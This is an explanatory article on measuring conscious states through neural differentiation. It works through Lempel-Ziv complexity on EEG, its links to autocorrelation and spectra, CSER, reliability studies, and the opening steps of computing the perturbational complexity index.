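# Neural differentiation as a measure of conscious states: Lempel-Ziv complexity, the perturbational complexity index and related measures

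## What is neural differentiation, and why might it follow experience?

Neural differentiation is the variety of activity patterns that a brain, or a population of neurons inside it, passes through over time. Neuroscientists study it because it tends to be high in people who are awake or dreaming, and low in people who are in dreamless sleep, under most general anaesthetics or unconscious after a brain injury. One common measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, counts the new patterns that appear as a computer scans a recording of brain activity from start to end. Another, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), applies the same kind of count to the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. Doctors would like such a measure for patients who cannot say whether they are conscious. Some researchers also ask whether it shows how varied a conscious person's experience is.

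The evidence for some link between neural differentiation and consciousness is broad. *Consciousness and complexity* (Sarasso, Casali and colleagues, 2021) identified 182 human studies that applied complexity-related measures to brain signals. Every study that compared consciousness with its absence found the measures reliable, although the literature search would have missed any unpublished failures. The usual explanation for the link starts by comparing a film with a badly tuned television.

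### Film and television noise

Someone watching a film sees a series of scenes with different people, places and events, while someone watching an untuned television keeps seeing flickering black and white noise. Yet two frames of noise are likely to differ more, pixel by pixel, than two frames of a film, as Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2022) note in *Measuring Stimulus-Evoked Neurophysiological Differentiation in Distinct Populations of Neurons*. If every pixel is black or white at random, any two frames differ at about half of their pixels, whereas a film frame is often nearly a copy of the one before it.

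In *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015) built a brain-imaging experiment on this contrast, and their terms are still used. Stimulus differentiation is how much the stimuli differ physically, for example pixel by pixel. Phenomenological differentiation is how many distinct experiences a person has over a period. Neurophysiological differentiation is how many distinct activity patterns a brain or neural population shows over a period, or how far apart those patterns are. Television noise has high stimulus differentiation and low phenomenological differentiation. The experiment tested which of the two neurophysiological differentiation follows.

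Noise is one of several cases in which differences between stimuli don't match differences in experience. Mensen, Marshall and Tononi (2017), in *EEG Differentiation Analysis and Stimulus Set Meaningfulness*, point to change blindness, in which viewers miss a large change in a scene, and to metamers, which are physically different stimuli that look identical. Stimuli that are identical or nearly identical can also look different. In the checker shadow illusion, two identical greys look different because of their surroundings, and a small change in the pixels of a photograph can turn a smile into a frown.

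Noise may not always look the same. Mensen and colleagues claim only that viewers can hardly tell two noise images apart after a brief look, especially with a gap in between. Some consciousness researchers hold that people experience far more detail than they can remember or report. If so, each frame of noise might look slightly different for an instant, too briefly for anyone to compare it with the next. The example still works in a weaker form, which assumes only that experiences during a film differ from one another more than experiences during noise do. That is hard to doubt.

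### From experience to activity, and back again

The argument for measuring neural differentiation starts from the premise that some difference in neural activity must support each difference in experience, as Mensen and colleagues put it. Philosophers would call this a supervenience claim, and most neuroscientists accept it without argument.

A little counting gives the next step. Let S be the set of states that the relevant part of the brain passes through during a four-minute clip, and E the set of experiences that the viewer has in that time. If the same state always comes with the same experience, then each state belongs to exactly one experience, and the number of experiences cannot exceed the number of states:

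|E| ≤ |S|

A viewer who has fifty distinguishable experiences must therefore pass through at least fifty different states of activity in whatever part of the brain supports experience. Researchers conclude that a measure of how varied this activity is should follow the variety of experience. Mayner and colleagues expect this match only to the extent that the measure captures the neural differences that matter.

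Fifty different experiences require at least fifty different neural states, but a brain could pass through five thousand states while having only those fifty experiences. For example, the light-sensitive cells of the retina respond differently to each frame of visual noise while the viewer goes on seeing the same thing. Researchers have also decoded the orientation of a masked pattern from activity in the primary visual cortex of people who could not guess the orientation correctly. Neural activity also fluctuates without any stimulus. A lack of variety in the right part of the brain would therefore limit how varied experience can be, but high variety does not guarantee that experience is varied or even present.

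Inferring the variety of experience from neural variety requires a stronger premise. *A survey of neurophysiological differentiation across mouse visual brain areas and timescales* (Gandhi, Mayner and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes a one-to-one mapping between percepts and activity patterns, which would turn the inequality into an equation. The paper restricts this assumption to the neurons that specifically support visual perception and gives the retina's photoreceptors as an example of cells for which it fails. Nobody yet knows which neurons qualify, according to the paper, so the premise is hard to test directly. In practice, an experimenter picks a brain region, measures its differentiation and checks whether the result agrees with what people report. A good match supports both the choice of region and the premise, but it is hard to test either one separately this way.

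The original premise requires some neural difference for each difference in experience, but doesn't specify how large the neural difference must be. Many indices measure distances between activity patterns, so they give large neural changes more weight than small ones. But when a mouse starts to run, activity across its visual cortex can change a good deal, and it doesn't follow that the mouse sees a much more varied scene. Experiments have to establish whether larger neural distances correspond to larger differences in experience.

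### Why variety is not enough

A system can have a very large number of possible states without seeming conscious. Tononi (2004), in *An information integration theory of consciousness*, illustrates this with a photodiode and a digital camera. A photodiode in front of a screen distinguishes light from dark, so it has two states and each reading carries 1 bit of information. A person who sees the same screen light up enters one of an enormous number of possible states, since every frame of every possible film would have put that person into a different one. A camera whose sensor consists of a million such photodiodes has this variety too. It has 2^1,000,000 possible states and would also respond differently to every frame of every film, but Tononi writes that nobody would believe it is conscious.

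On this account, the camera lacks integration, the degree to which a system's parts affect one another so that it acts as a whole. The photodiodes in its sensor have no effect on their neighbours, so if someone cut the chip into a million pieces, each piece would work exactly as before. No single thing therefore has the huge repertoire, which exists only in an outside observer's description. By contrast, when surgeons cut the connections between a brain's two hemispheres, the result, as Tononi describes it, is two separate subjects, each with a smaller repertoire. He also observes that people cannot see the colours in a scene separately from the shapes, or the left half of the visual field independently of the right.

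The camera argument will not persuade readers who do not share its intuition about cameras, but it does show a practical weakness in any measure of variety alone, since a set of independent noise sources would score close to the maximum. Conversely, if all the neurons in a region fire and fall silent together, they affect one another strongly but produce few distinct patterns. Sarasso and colleagues therefore reserve the word "complexity" for integration and differentiation together, and argue that the successful measures all gauge the two jointly, by different methods. Orłowski and Bola (2023), in *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness*, disagree in part. They hold that PCI reflects both properties, but that the Lempel-Ziv complexity of ongoing activity reflects only how random the signal is.

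### Level and content

Researchers use these indices to support two claims. The first is that differentiation falls as consciousness fades and recovers when consciousness returns. This claim is about the level of consciousness, meaning whether and to what degree someone is conscious. The second is that in someone who stays fully awake, differentiation rises and falls with the variety of what that person sees, hears or thinks. This claim is about content, meaning what a conscious person is experiencing at a given time. Tononi makes the same distinction between the quantity of consciousness and its quality.

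The claims about level and content can lead to different predictions. A person who stares at television noise for five minutes is as conscious as ever, but their experience hardly varies. An index that followed the content would drop, while an index of level ought to stay the same. In Tononi's theory, the level depends on the repertoire of states available to the brain, however few of them it visits. Seeing a blank screen is a conscious experience because it rules out countless others, whether or not the viewer thinks of them. On this reading, an EEG of someone at rest samples only the states the brain visited during the recording, which bear on content, while the claim about level concerns all the states it could visit. This is one reason for using a magnetic pulse to probe the rest.

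Evidence for one claim therefore does not automatically count for the other. Orłowski and Bola raise this objection to the many studies that compare waking with sleep, anaesthesia or psychedelic states. These transitions change much else in the brain and mind besides consciousness, so a fall in diversity during sleep cannot show that diversity specifically follows the variability of experience. They recommend experiments that keep people in one state and change only the content of their experience. Such experiments test the link more directly, but attention can still differ between conditions, since a film holds it better than noise does.

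### Unresponsive is not the same as unconscious

Testing the claim about level requires knowing who is conscious, and behaviour is a poor guide. A sleeper having a vivid dream is conscious but does not answer questions. Researchers call this state disconnected consciousness, meaning that the person has experiences but the outside world does not drive them. *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, a study of anaesthesia and sleep, contrasts it with the connected state of normal waking, in which sensory information shapes experience, and with unconsciousness, in which there is no experience.

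During surgery, a muscle-blocking drug can also make a conscious patient appear unconscious. In the isolated forearm technique, an anaesthetist keeps the drug out of one arm, so that a patient who hears a command can still move that hand. The review *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 apparently anaesthetised patients (34.8%) responded at some point.

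For this reason, Sarasso and colleagues count consciousness as present if a person reports an experience at the time, reports one afterwards (on waking from a dream, say), or shows small but reliable behavioural signs. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) stress in *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?* that reports have faults too. For example, people forget their experiences. In *Assessing sleep consciousness within subjects using a serial awakening paradigm*, Siclari, LaRocque and colleagues (2013) woke seven people every 15 to 30 minutes over a total of 44 nights. They tried to allow for forgetting by keeping a separate category for sleepers who knew that they had been experiencing something but could not recall what. This helps, but it misses sleepers who have forgotten that they experienced anything.

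Researchers divide sleep into stages, mainly using the EEG. N1 is the drowsy passage into sleep, N2 is light sleep, and N3 is deep sleep, with large slow waves that arise as cortical neurons alternate together between activity and silence. These three stages make up non-REM (NREM) sleep. In REM sleep, the eyes move rapidly, most muscles relax, and the EEG looks much as it does in waking. Early studies found that more than 70% of people woken from REM sleep reported dreams, and that dreams were rare in other stages. But when researchers later asked about any experience, not just dreams, people often reported one after waking from NREM sleep and occasionally reported none after waking from REM sleep, according to *What about dreams?*, a review of dream research.

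*A dream EEG and mentation database* now pools recordings from 2,643 awakenings of 505 people, and features of the EEG predict reports of experience within both REM and NREM sleep. Some people in N3 sleep are dreaming, so N3 is an imperfect stand-in for unconsciousness.

After severe brain injury, clinicians classify patients largely by their behaviour. A patient in a coma lies with closed eyes and cannot be roused. A patient in the vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, has periods of wakefulness with open eyes but shows no sign of awareness. A patient in the minimally conscious state shows slight or fluctuating signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with the eyes or sometimes obeying a command. A patient with locked-in syndrome can look similar at the bedside but is conscious and almost completely paralysed. Because a vegetative diagnosis is based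 on an absence of signs, some patients who receive it may be conscious but unable to show it. A measure independent of behaviour would matter most for these patients, but it is also hardest to check in them.

### What the recordings pick up

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp. The signal comes mainly from large groups of neurons that are active in synchrony within a patch of cortex. EEG can track rapid changes in this signal, and Mensen and colleagues sampled about 250 electrodes a thousand times a second. But the skull and scalp blur the signal, so each electrode picks up a mixture from a wide area.

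Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity more precisely but tracks it more slowly, because it measures changes in blood oxygen that lag behind neural activity by several seconds. Boly and colleagues took one image of the brain every 1.1 seconds, in slices 4 millimetres thick. Each small block of tissue in these images contains an enormous number of neurons.

Electrodes inside the skull avoid much of the blurring. In some people with epilepsy, surgeons place them on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography) or deep within it (stereo-EEG) to find where seizures begin. The electrodes cover only the regions needed for the patient's treatment. In mice, researchers can record individual neurons. Gandhi and colleagues analysed the firing of about 21,000 neurons across 58 mice, using Neuropixels probes, which are thin shafts with 384 recording channels each. Mayner and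 colleagues instead filmed neurons containing a fluorescent protein that brightens when the neurons are active.

What counts as a distinct neural state depends on the recording method, which affects the argument from experience to neural activity. Two patterns that differ neuron by neuron can look identical at the scalp, so a monotonous EEG does not strictly rule out varied experience. Single-cell recordings largely avoid this problem in the few regions they reach, but most come from mice, which cannot describe what they see.

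## How does Lempel-Ziv complexity count patterns, and what drives its value?

Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced Lempel-Ziv complexity in 1976 to measure the complexity of any finite sequence of symbols. The same idea underlies common file compression methods, which store a repeated passage once and then point back to it. A string with many repeats compresses well and has a low complexity. To use the measure on an EEG, researchers first turn the recording into a string of 0s and 1s, and how they do this can affect the result a good deal.

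### Splitting a string into words

A computer reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words. Each word is the shortest stretch, starting right after the previous word, that has not appeared earlier in the string. The complexity is the number of words. *On the Distribution Function of the Complexity of Finite Sequences* specifies that a word ending at position j must not occur anywhere in the first j − 1 digits. Only the last word may break this rule, because the string can end before a new stretch appears.

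The string 0001101001000101 splits into six words:

| Word | Why the word ends there |
|---|---|
| 0 | The first digit is always new. |
| 001 | 0 and 00 have appeared before, but 001 has not. |
| 10 | 1 has appeared before, but 10 has not. |
| 100 | 1 and 10 have appeared before, but 100 has not. |
| 1000 | 100 has now appeared before, but 1000 has not. |
| 101 | The string ends. 101 already appeared at digits 5 to 7, but the leftover digits still count as a word. |

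An earlier copy may overlap the new word. In the second row, for example, the 00 at digits 2 and 3 is not new because digits 1 and 2 are also 00. Overlap matters most in regular strings. In 0101010101010101, the first word is 0 and the second is 1. From the third digit on, every digit repeats the one two places before it, so the computer finds nothing new and the remaining 14 digits form the third and last word. Nagarajan, Szczepanski and Wajnryb, in *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv*, describe the same process as copying earlier material for as long as possible and inserting a new digit when copying fails. The alternating string takes two insertions and one copy.

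Ziv and Lempel published a different rule in 1978, which *Lempel-Ziv* (2017) sets out formally. This rule compares each stretch only with the words already on the list, not with the rest of the earlier string. It splits the irregular string into seven words (0, 00, 1, 10, 100, 1000, 101) and the alternating string into seven as well (0, 1, 01, 010, 10, 101, 0101). The 1978 rule therefore gives both strings the same count at sixteen digits, although it can separate them when they are longer. EEG researchers use versions of both rules under the same name.

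### From a count to a score

Longer strings contain more words, so researchers divide the count by the number expected from a random string of the same length, which is about N/log2 N for a long string of N binary digits. There are only 2^k different words of k digits, so the short words soon run out in a random string, and later words have to be about log2 N digits long to be new.

For the two examples, N is 16 and N/log2 N is 4, so the irregular string scores 6/4 = 1.5 and the alternating string scores 3/4 = 0.75. Both scores are far too high. Researchers often treat N/log2 N as a maximum, which would rule out any score above 1, and a perfectly predictable string should score close to 0. The formula inflates the scores of short strings and is accurate only for very long ones. An alternating string of 2,500 digits, which one EEG channel yields in ten seconds at 250 samples per second, still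 has three words but scores 0.014.

Ziv proved that as the string gets longer, the score approaches the entropy rate of the process that produced it, provided the process's statistics stay the same over time. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next digit given all the digits before it. Tosses of a fair coin have an entropy rate of 1 bit per toss. The alternating string has an entropy rate of 0, even though half its digits are 0s and half are 1s, because each digit determines the next. The score converges slowly, especially for signals in which the distant past still affects the present, as it usually does in brain signals.

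Another way to normalise the count is to shuffle the digits of the string, count the words again and divide the first count by the second. The shuffled copy keeps the original's length and proportion of 0s and 1s, so this corrects for both. For example, a long string that is 90% 0s, in completely random order, has an entropy rate of only 0.47 bits per digit. It scores about 0.47 when its count is divided by N/log2 N, but about 1 when its count is divided by that of a shuffled copy.

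### From an EEG recording to a string

Later studies have often reused the procedure that Schartner, Seth and colleagues described in *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (2015). Their data came from seven volunteers who received the anaesthetic propofol while 256 electrodes recorded their EEG. The researchers removed obvious artefacts, filtered out interference from mains electricity and kept 250 samples per second. They subtracted a weighted sum of the neighbouring electrodes' signals from each electrode's signal to undo some of the blurring by the skull. They then chose 25 electrodes spread evenly over the scalp and divided the recording into ten-second segments.

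For each segment, they first used the Hilbert transform to find the amplitude of every channel at every moment. The amplitude is the current size of the oscillation, regardless of whether the wave is at a peak or a trough. A channel gets a 1 whenever its amplitude is above its mean amplitude for the segment, and a 0 otherwise. This discards the overall strength of the signal, so doubling a channel's voltage throughout the segment would not change its digits.

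The digits form a grid of 25 rows, one for each channel, and 2,500 columns, one for each moment. Schartner and colleagues joined the columns end to end into one string of 62,500 digits, so all 25 digits for one moment come before those for the next. They used a compression program to count the words in the string, then divided this count by the count for a shuffled copy. One shuffle was enough, since the count varied by less than 0.002% across 50 shuffles. Other versions of the Lempel-Ziv algorithm gave nearly identical results.

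This score, computed on all channels joined into one string, is called LZc. Other researchers score each channel separately and average the results, which gives LZs. The two can differ greatly. If all 25 channels carry the same random signal, LZs is 1 because each channel is unpredictable by itself, but LZc is close to 0 because the joined string consists of blocks of 25 identical digits. Even a random string of 62,500 digits splits into words of only about 16 digits, fewer than the 25 that describe a single moment. LZc therefore depends heavily on which channels are active together, while LZs depends only on how each channel changes over time.

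Schartner and colleagues also computed two entropy measures. Amplitude coalition entropy (ACE) is the entropy of the set of active channels, so it is high when that set keeps changing. Synchrony coalition entropy (SCE) is the corresponding measure for the sets of channels whose oscillations are synchronized.

The perturbational complexity index uses a different threshold and normalisation, so its values are on another scale.

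### Why noise scores highest

Random noise has the highest possible LZc. Schartner and colleagues filled a grid of 25 channels and 2,500 moments with random 0s and 1s and obtained a score of 1. They then replaced the channels one by one with copies of the first, and the score fell steadily until it was close to 0. In a second simulation, they kept the channels separate but sorted longer and longer stretches of each one so that all the 0s came before all the 1s, and the score fell again. Shuffling a real waking EEG also raised its score.

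As Orłowski and Bola argue, LZc therefore measures how unpredictable the activity is, not how organised it is. Schartner and colleagues likewise write that, for ongoing activity, it strictly reflects differentiation, not integration. If anything, connections between channels lower the score, because they make one channel predictable from another.

SCE behaves somewhat differently from LZc and ACE. Schartner and colleagues simulated eight groups of oscillators that tend to synchronize with one another. SCE was low both when the groups ran almost independently and when they were all synchronized. It peaked in between, at a setting where LZc and ACE were lowest. But SCE is also highest when pairs of channels go in and out of synchrony at random, so it too measures a kind of randomness.

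Because noise scores highest, differentiation cannot follow the level of consciousness over the whole range of the index. At most, it can do so over the range of scores that living brains produce. Researchers also need to check a high score for other causes, such as tense muscles near the electrodes, before taking it as a sign of rich conscious experience.

### Would a simpler statistic do as well?

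If Lempel-Ziv complexity measures unpredictability, conventional statistics such as the lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) may already contain the same information. AC1 is the correlation between each sample of a signal and the next. It is close to 1 for a smooth signal and 0 for pure noise. A smooth signal stays on the same side of a threshold for many samples, which produces long runs of the same digit and few new words, so complexity should be low when AC1 is high.

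Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, tested this on simulated signals and on EEG. Their simplest simulation was a chain of 0s and 1s that switches from one digit to the other with the same probability q at every step. For such a chain,

q = (1 − AC1)/2

and the entropy rate is

h = H2((1 − AC1)/2), where H2(q) = −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2(1 − q).

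If AC1 is 0.6, the chain switches at 20% of steps, and its entropy rate is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72 bits. If AC1 is 0.9, it switches at 5% of steps, and the entropy rate falls to 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074 = 0.29 bits. The complexity of the simulated chains followed the entropy rate but stayed somewhat above it, as expected from the bias of finite strings. Montoya and colleagues found the same inverse relation between autocorrelation and complexity in random fractal patterns, which have correlations over longer distances.

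The result for the chain was nearly inevitable, because its only parameter, the probability of switching, determines AC1, the entropy rate and every other statistic. Brain signals are much more complicated, so the EEG results matter more. In 1,632 single trials from 51 people looking at pictures of happy faces, complexity fell roughly linearly as AC1 rose. In a recording of one person at rest, AC1 was higher and complexity lower with the eyes closed than with the eyes open. Montoya and colleagues conclude that Lempel-Ziv complexity may add nothing to standard correlation measures in typical EEG recordings. They recommend checking autocorrelation before reading anything more into a change in complexity.

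That recommendation is sensible, but the EEG test was narrow. Montoya and colleagues filtered the signals to the alpha band, from 8 to 13 Hz, which leaves something close to a regular wave. In a pure 10 Hz wave sampled every 2 milliseconds, neighbouring samples correlate at about 0.99, regardless of brain state. Complexity and autocorrelation cannot diverge much in such a signal. The filter also removes the slow waves of deep sleep and all fast activity. The researchers set the threshold at the median of the signal, whereas LZc uses the mean amplitude. The resting data came from a single person, and neither recording included a loss of consciousness. The test therefore does not show how far AC1 could account for the change in LZc during sleep or anaesthesia.

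Montoya and colleagues themselves say that the two measures are not mathematically equivalent, and Nagarajan and colleagues give a clear example. They simulated the process

x_t = 0.8 x_{t−1} − 0.5 x_{t−2} + noise

in two versions. One had noise from a normal distribution, and the other had noise from a log-normal distribution, which is lopsided and occasionally produces very large values. Both versions have exactly the same autocorrelation function, with an AC1 of 0.53. Yet over 100 runs of each, the version with log-normal noise had significantly lower Lempel-Ziv complexity. Two signals can therefore differ in complexity when their autocorrelations are identical at every lag.

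### Removing everything except the spectrum

Researchers often state the same objection in terms of the power spectrum, which shows how strong a signal is at each frequency. The spectrum contains the same information as the full autocorrelation function, so a measure that depends only on one depends only on the other. To test whether complexity reflects anything more, researchers compare a recording with phase-randomised surrogates.

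A Fourier transform breaks the recording into sine waves, each with a size and a phase (the point in its cycle where it starts). To make a surrogate, the computer keeps the sizes, replaces the phases with random ones and adds the waves back together. The surrogate has the same spectrum as the recording but loses any structure that depended on how the waves lined up. If the spectrum alone determined complexity, the two would have about the same score, and their ratio would stay near 1 in every state.

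When Schartner and colleagues divided their scores by those of phase-randomised surrogates, the differences between waking, sedation and unconsciousness changed little. They found no significant correlation across the seven volunteers between the change in complexity and the change in delta power, the share of the signal at 1 to 4 Hz. However, a test with only seven people would detect only very strong correlations.

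The surrogate test counts against the claim that LZc only summarizes the spectrum. But Schartner and colleagues gave each channel its own random phases, which also destroys correlations between channels, so the remaining difference could come from channels becoming more alike under propofol. The average correlation between channels is a conventional statistic, and in the same data it separated waking from unconsciousness almost perfectly, as did delta power. Complexity had no clear advantage in that comparison, although LZc also detected mild sedation, which delta power detected poorly.

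A difference from the surrogates also doesn't show what kind of structure the signal contains. Nagarajan and colleagues tested their two simulated processes with three methods of making surrogates, including two that try to keep the distribution of values as well as the spectrum. With log-normal noise, all three methods led them to reject the hypothesis that the process was linear, even though it was linear by construction. The noise had produced the difference, but a researcher who found such a difference in an EEG might wrongly attribute it to complicated nonlinear dynamics in the brain.

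### Estimating the entropy rate directly

A different reply starts from the fact that Lempel-Ziv complexity estimates the entropy rate, and looks for a better estimate. Complexity via state-space entropy rate (CSER) does this without turning the signal into 0s and 1s. It assumes that hidden variables, which change according to linear rules with some random noise, produce the recorded voltages. After fitting this model, a computer predicts each sample from the ones before it. For a single channel, the entropy rate is then

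h = ½ log(2πe σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the prediction errors. A signal that is harder to predict has larger errors and a higher h. Researchers rescale each signal to the same overall variance first, so a stronger signal doesn't get a higher value just for being stronger. In simulations, CSER came close to the true entropy rate within about 1,000 samples, while Lempel-Ziv complexity needed far more when signals had a long memory.

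CSER also lets researchers divide the entropy rate among frequency bands. A standard theorem relates σ² to the average log power spectrum over all frequencies. Each band contributes part of that average, and the parts add up exactly to the total. Lempel-Ziv complexity can't be divided this way. Filtering a signal into bands and computing the complexity of each gives values that don't add up to the complexity of the original signal.

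CSER changed in the same direction as Lempel-Ziv complexity in recordings of 15 people who had taken LSD or a placebo, nine people awake and in dreamless NREM sleep, and four monkeys awake and under anaesthesia. In all three datasets, frequencies above 25 Hz, the gamma band, contributed most to the change. With LSD, every other band changed slightly in the opposite direction to the total.

The emphasis on gamma needs some caution. The recordings covered frequencies up to about 100 Hz, so the gamma band took up three quarters of the range, and a wider band can contribute more to an average over frequencies. At the scalp, muscle activity also overlaps with gamma. Dominicus, Lodema and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and state-dependency of EEG connectivity, complexity and network characteristics*, discarded everything above 20 Hz to reduce muscle contamination. Muscle activity is a less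 likely explanation for the monkey results, because those electrodes lay on the surface of the brain.

CSER can also follow changes from one sample to the next, whereas a Lempel-Ziv count needs several seconds of EEG. In a single monkey that heard a series of tones, unexpected tones raised the entropy rate more than expected ones did. This difference peaked about 20 milliseconds before the difference in the voltage response. But a second analysis that refitted the model in short time windows found no significant difference between the tones.

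CSER gives the study of entropy a sounder basis, but the objection about the spectrum still applies. The theorem that allows CSER to be split into frequency bands also implies that a single channel's CSER depends only on the shape of its spectrum. When the developers computed CSER and Lempel-Ziv complexity one channel at a time, the two measures distinguished the states about equally well. Changes in the spectrum may therefore be enough to produce most of the differences that LZs detects. The surrogate test suggests that something else also contributes to LZc, most likely relations between channels.

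If a simple change in the balance of slow and fast activity can produce a high score, then a high score is weaker evidence of a large repertoire of brain states. The indices can still be useful as markers of consciousness.

### How the settings change the score

The researcher's choices, such as the sampling rate, affect the score by changing how predictable the string is. The chain with an AC1 of 0.9 has an entropy rate of 0.29 bits per digit. Recording only every second digit lowers the correlation between neighbours to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and raises the entropy rate to 0.45 bits per digit, so the score rises by more than half even though the process is the same. Filtering out high frequencies lowers the score because it makes the signal smoother.

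Filters can also change the comparison between states. In the unfiltered data of Schartner and colleagues, LZc was clearly higher in waking than in unconsciousness for six of the seven volunteers. When the researchers kept only frequencies from 4 to 8 Hz, LZc was clearly higher in waking for one volunteer, clearly lower for two, and not substantially different for the other four.

The threshold determines which aspect of the signal the string describes. If it is the median voltage, a steady 10 Hz rhythm crosses it about twenty times a second, and the string follows the individual waves. With the mean Hilbert amplitude as the threshold, the string follows slower changes in the rhythm's amplitude. Two studies that both report Lempel-Ziv complexity use different thresholds and normalizations. *Functional Connectivity and Complexity in the Phenomenological Model*, a study of Alzheimer's disease,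 uses the median of the EEG samples and divides the pattern count by N/log2 N. *Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects*, a study of depression, uses the mean amplitude and divides by the count for a shuffled signal.

Segment length matters because of the bias in short strings. The depression study analysed 100 seconds at a time, or 25,000 samples. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* uses ten-second segments to limit the effect of short segments on LZc, and excludes values below the 25th or above the 75th percentile before averaging. The number of channels also matters, because nearby electrodes pick up much the same activity, so adding more of them is likely to make the joined string more repetitive.

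Comparisons within a study can hold even when the number of channels or the segment length changes. Schartner and colleagues repeated their analysis with 5, 10, 50 and 100 channels, and with segments from 0.2 to 20 seconds long. The differences between states stayed broadly the same, except that one volunteer showed a significant difference only with segments of at least two seconds.

A cut-off for consciousness has to come from recordings with the same equipment and settings, or from the same person in a known state, because absolute LZc scores can differ between studies. Patel (2019), in *Using long-wear electroencephalography to ascertain the variability of Lempel-Ziv Complexity*, reused the LZc program of Schartner and colleagues, with ten-second segments, the same kind of threshold and a similar spatial filter, but recorded people at home with portable equipment and 19 channels instead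 of 25. The two participants' average waking scores were 0.67 and 0.64. In the data of Schartner and colleagues, average scores stayed above about 0.75 even when the volunteers were unconscious, so a cut-off from that study would classify Patel's participants as unconscious while they were awake.

### Does a person get the same score twice?

Even with fixed settings, a clinical measure must give similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Dominicus and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested this for complexity measures of EEG. They cite one study, with a limited sample, that found moderate reliability over two months for several entropy measures.

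*Short-term and long-term test-retest reliability of memory*, which concerns the statistical memory of EEG signals, has more encouraging results from 60 healthy young adults. It analysed microstates, which are patterns of voltage across the scalp that each last a fraction of a second. The study treated the sequence of microstates as a string and measured its complexity with two Lempel-Ziv algorithms, along with three other statistics. Reliability, on a scale where 1 means that differences between people persist perfectly, was 0.83 to 0.90 for sessions 90 minutes apart and 0.65 to 0.79 for sessions 30 days apart. By the usual standards, this is good over the short term and moderate to good over the long term. But a string of microstates is quite different from the strings used for LZs and LZc, so those measures could be more or less reliable.

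Patel examined LZc in much more detail, but in only two people. A 74-year-old woman wore electrodes for eight days and a 40-year-old woman wore them for four, and Patel computed LZc for every ten seconds of recording. The waking scores had standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.08. Five-minute waking averages sometimes dropped as low as 0.19 in one woman and 0.27 in the other, far below their deep-sleep averages of 0.52 and 0.45. It would be implausible to conclude from these drops that the women were briefly less conscious than in deep sleep.

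Movement is an obvious possible cause of this variation. The women were walking around and doing ordinary things at home, and a tug on the cables can disturb many channels at once, which makes them more alike and lowers LZc. Patel doubts that movement explains all of the variation, because the scores varied about as much during sleep, relative to their average. Real changes in alertness could also contribute, since a waking day includes drowsiness and daydreaming as well as concentration. Without a record of what the women were experiencing, it is impossible to tell these causes apart.

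Averages over 20 minutes were more consistent than averages over less than 10, although researchers typically record for only 5 to 15 minutes in each condition. Patel also found significant differences between whole days and takes these as a warning about the measure, but with thousands of segments per day, even tiny differences are statistically significant. The daily averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.70 in the first woman and from 0.63 to 0.65 in the second, while the gaps between waking and deep sleep were 0.15 and 0.19, respectively.

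## How is the perturbational complexity index computed?

Noise can raise the Lempel-Ziv complexity of ongoing EEG. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) avoids much of this problem by counting patterns only in activity that a magnetic pulse causes. Researchers deliver the same pulse to the same patch of cortex many times, average the EEG that follows, and measure how varied the average response is.

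### Why use a pulse?

Suppose that the voltage at one electrode after pulse number i is

y_i(t) = r(t) + n_i(t)

where t is the time since the pulse, r(t) is a response that is the same every time, and n_i(t) is everything else the electrode picks up. If n_i has a standard deviation of σ and is unrelated to the timing of the pulses, averaging over N pulses leaves r(t) intact and shrinks the rest to σ/√N. With 150 pulses, 10 microvolts of background activity shrink to about 0.8. Researchers usually vary the interval between pulses, which keeps an ongoing brain rhythm from falling into step with them. In *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, for example, the interval varied between 2 and 2.5 seconds.

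A pulse also gives better evidence of cause and effect than a recording at rest. If two regions are active together at rest, one may be driving the other, or both may be receiving signals from a third. If a pulse hits only one region and activity appears in another 50 milliseconds later, the activity must have spread from the first, unless the pulse had side effects elsewhere.

However, averaging also weakens real responses whose timing varies slightly from pulse to pulse, because they partly cancel out, as noise does. PCI therefore measures only the repeatable part of the brain's reaction.

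### How the pulse reaches the brain

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a researcher holds a coil against the head and passes about 5,000 amperes through the coil for a few hundred microseconds. The coil's magnetic field passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the brain, which makes neurons fire. With the usual figure-of-eight coil, the electric field falls to half its maximum strength little more than a centimetre below the surface of the cortex, so the pulse mainly excites a patch of superficial cortex. Activity then spreads to deeper and more distant regions through the brain's own connections. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the physics and pitfalls in detail.

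Recording EEG during TMS is difficult because the pulse produces a voltage of more than 10 millivolts at the electrodes, about a thousand times the size of a normal EEG signal. The pulse used to overload amplifiers for up to several seconds, but modern amplifiers recover within about 5 milliseconds, soon enough to record most of the brain's response.

Before PCI, TMS-EEG experiments had shown that the brain's response to stimulation changes when people lose consciousness. It either stayed close to the stimulated site or spread widely as a uniform wave. Researchers had no common scale for these differences, and *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced PCI to provide one.

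### From 150 pulses to a grid of 0s and 1s

Casali and colleagues recorded from 60 electrodes and typically delivered 200 or more pulses per session. They discarded contaminated recordings and averaged the rest. The example they use to illustrate the method averages 150 responses.

They then estimated which parts of the cortex had produced the voltages at the scalp. Their model divided the cortex into a few thousand small patches, called sources. Sixty measurements cannot determine thousands of unknown currents, because many combinations of currents would produce the same voltages. The researchers therefore used a weighted minimum norm method, which favours the solution with the least total current and produces a blurred map. Since the method calculates every source from the same 60 channels, the map contains at most 60 independent time courses.

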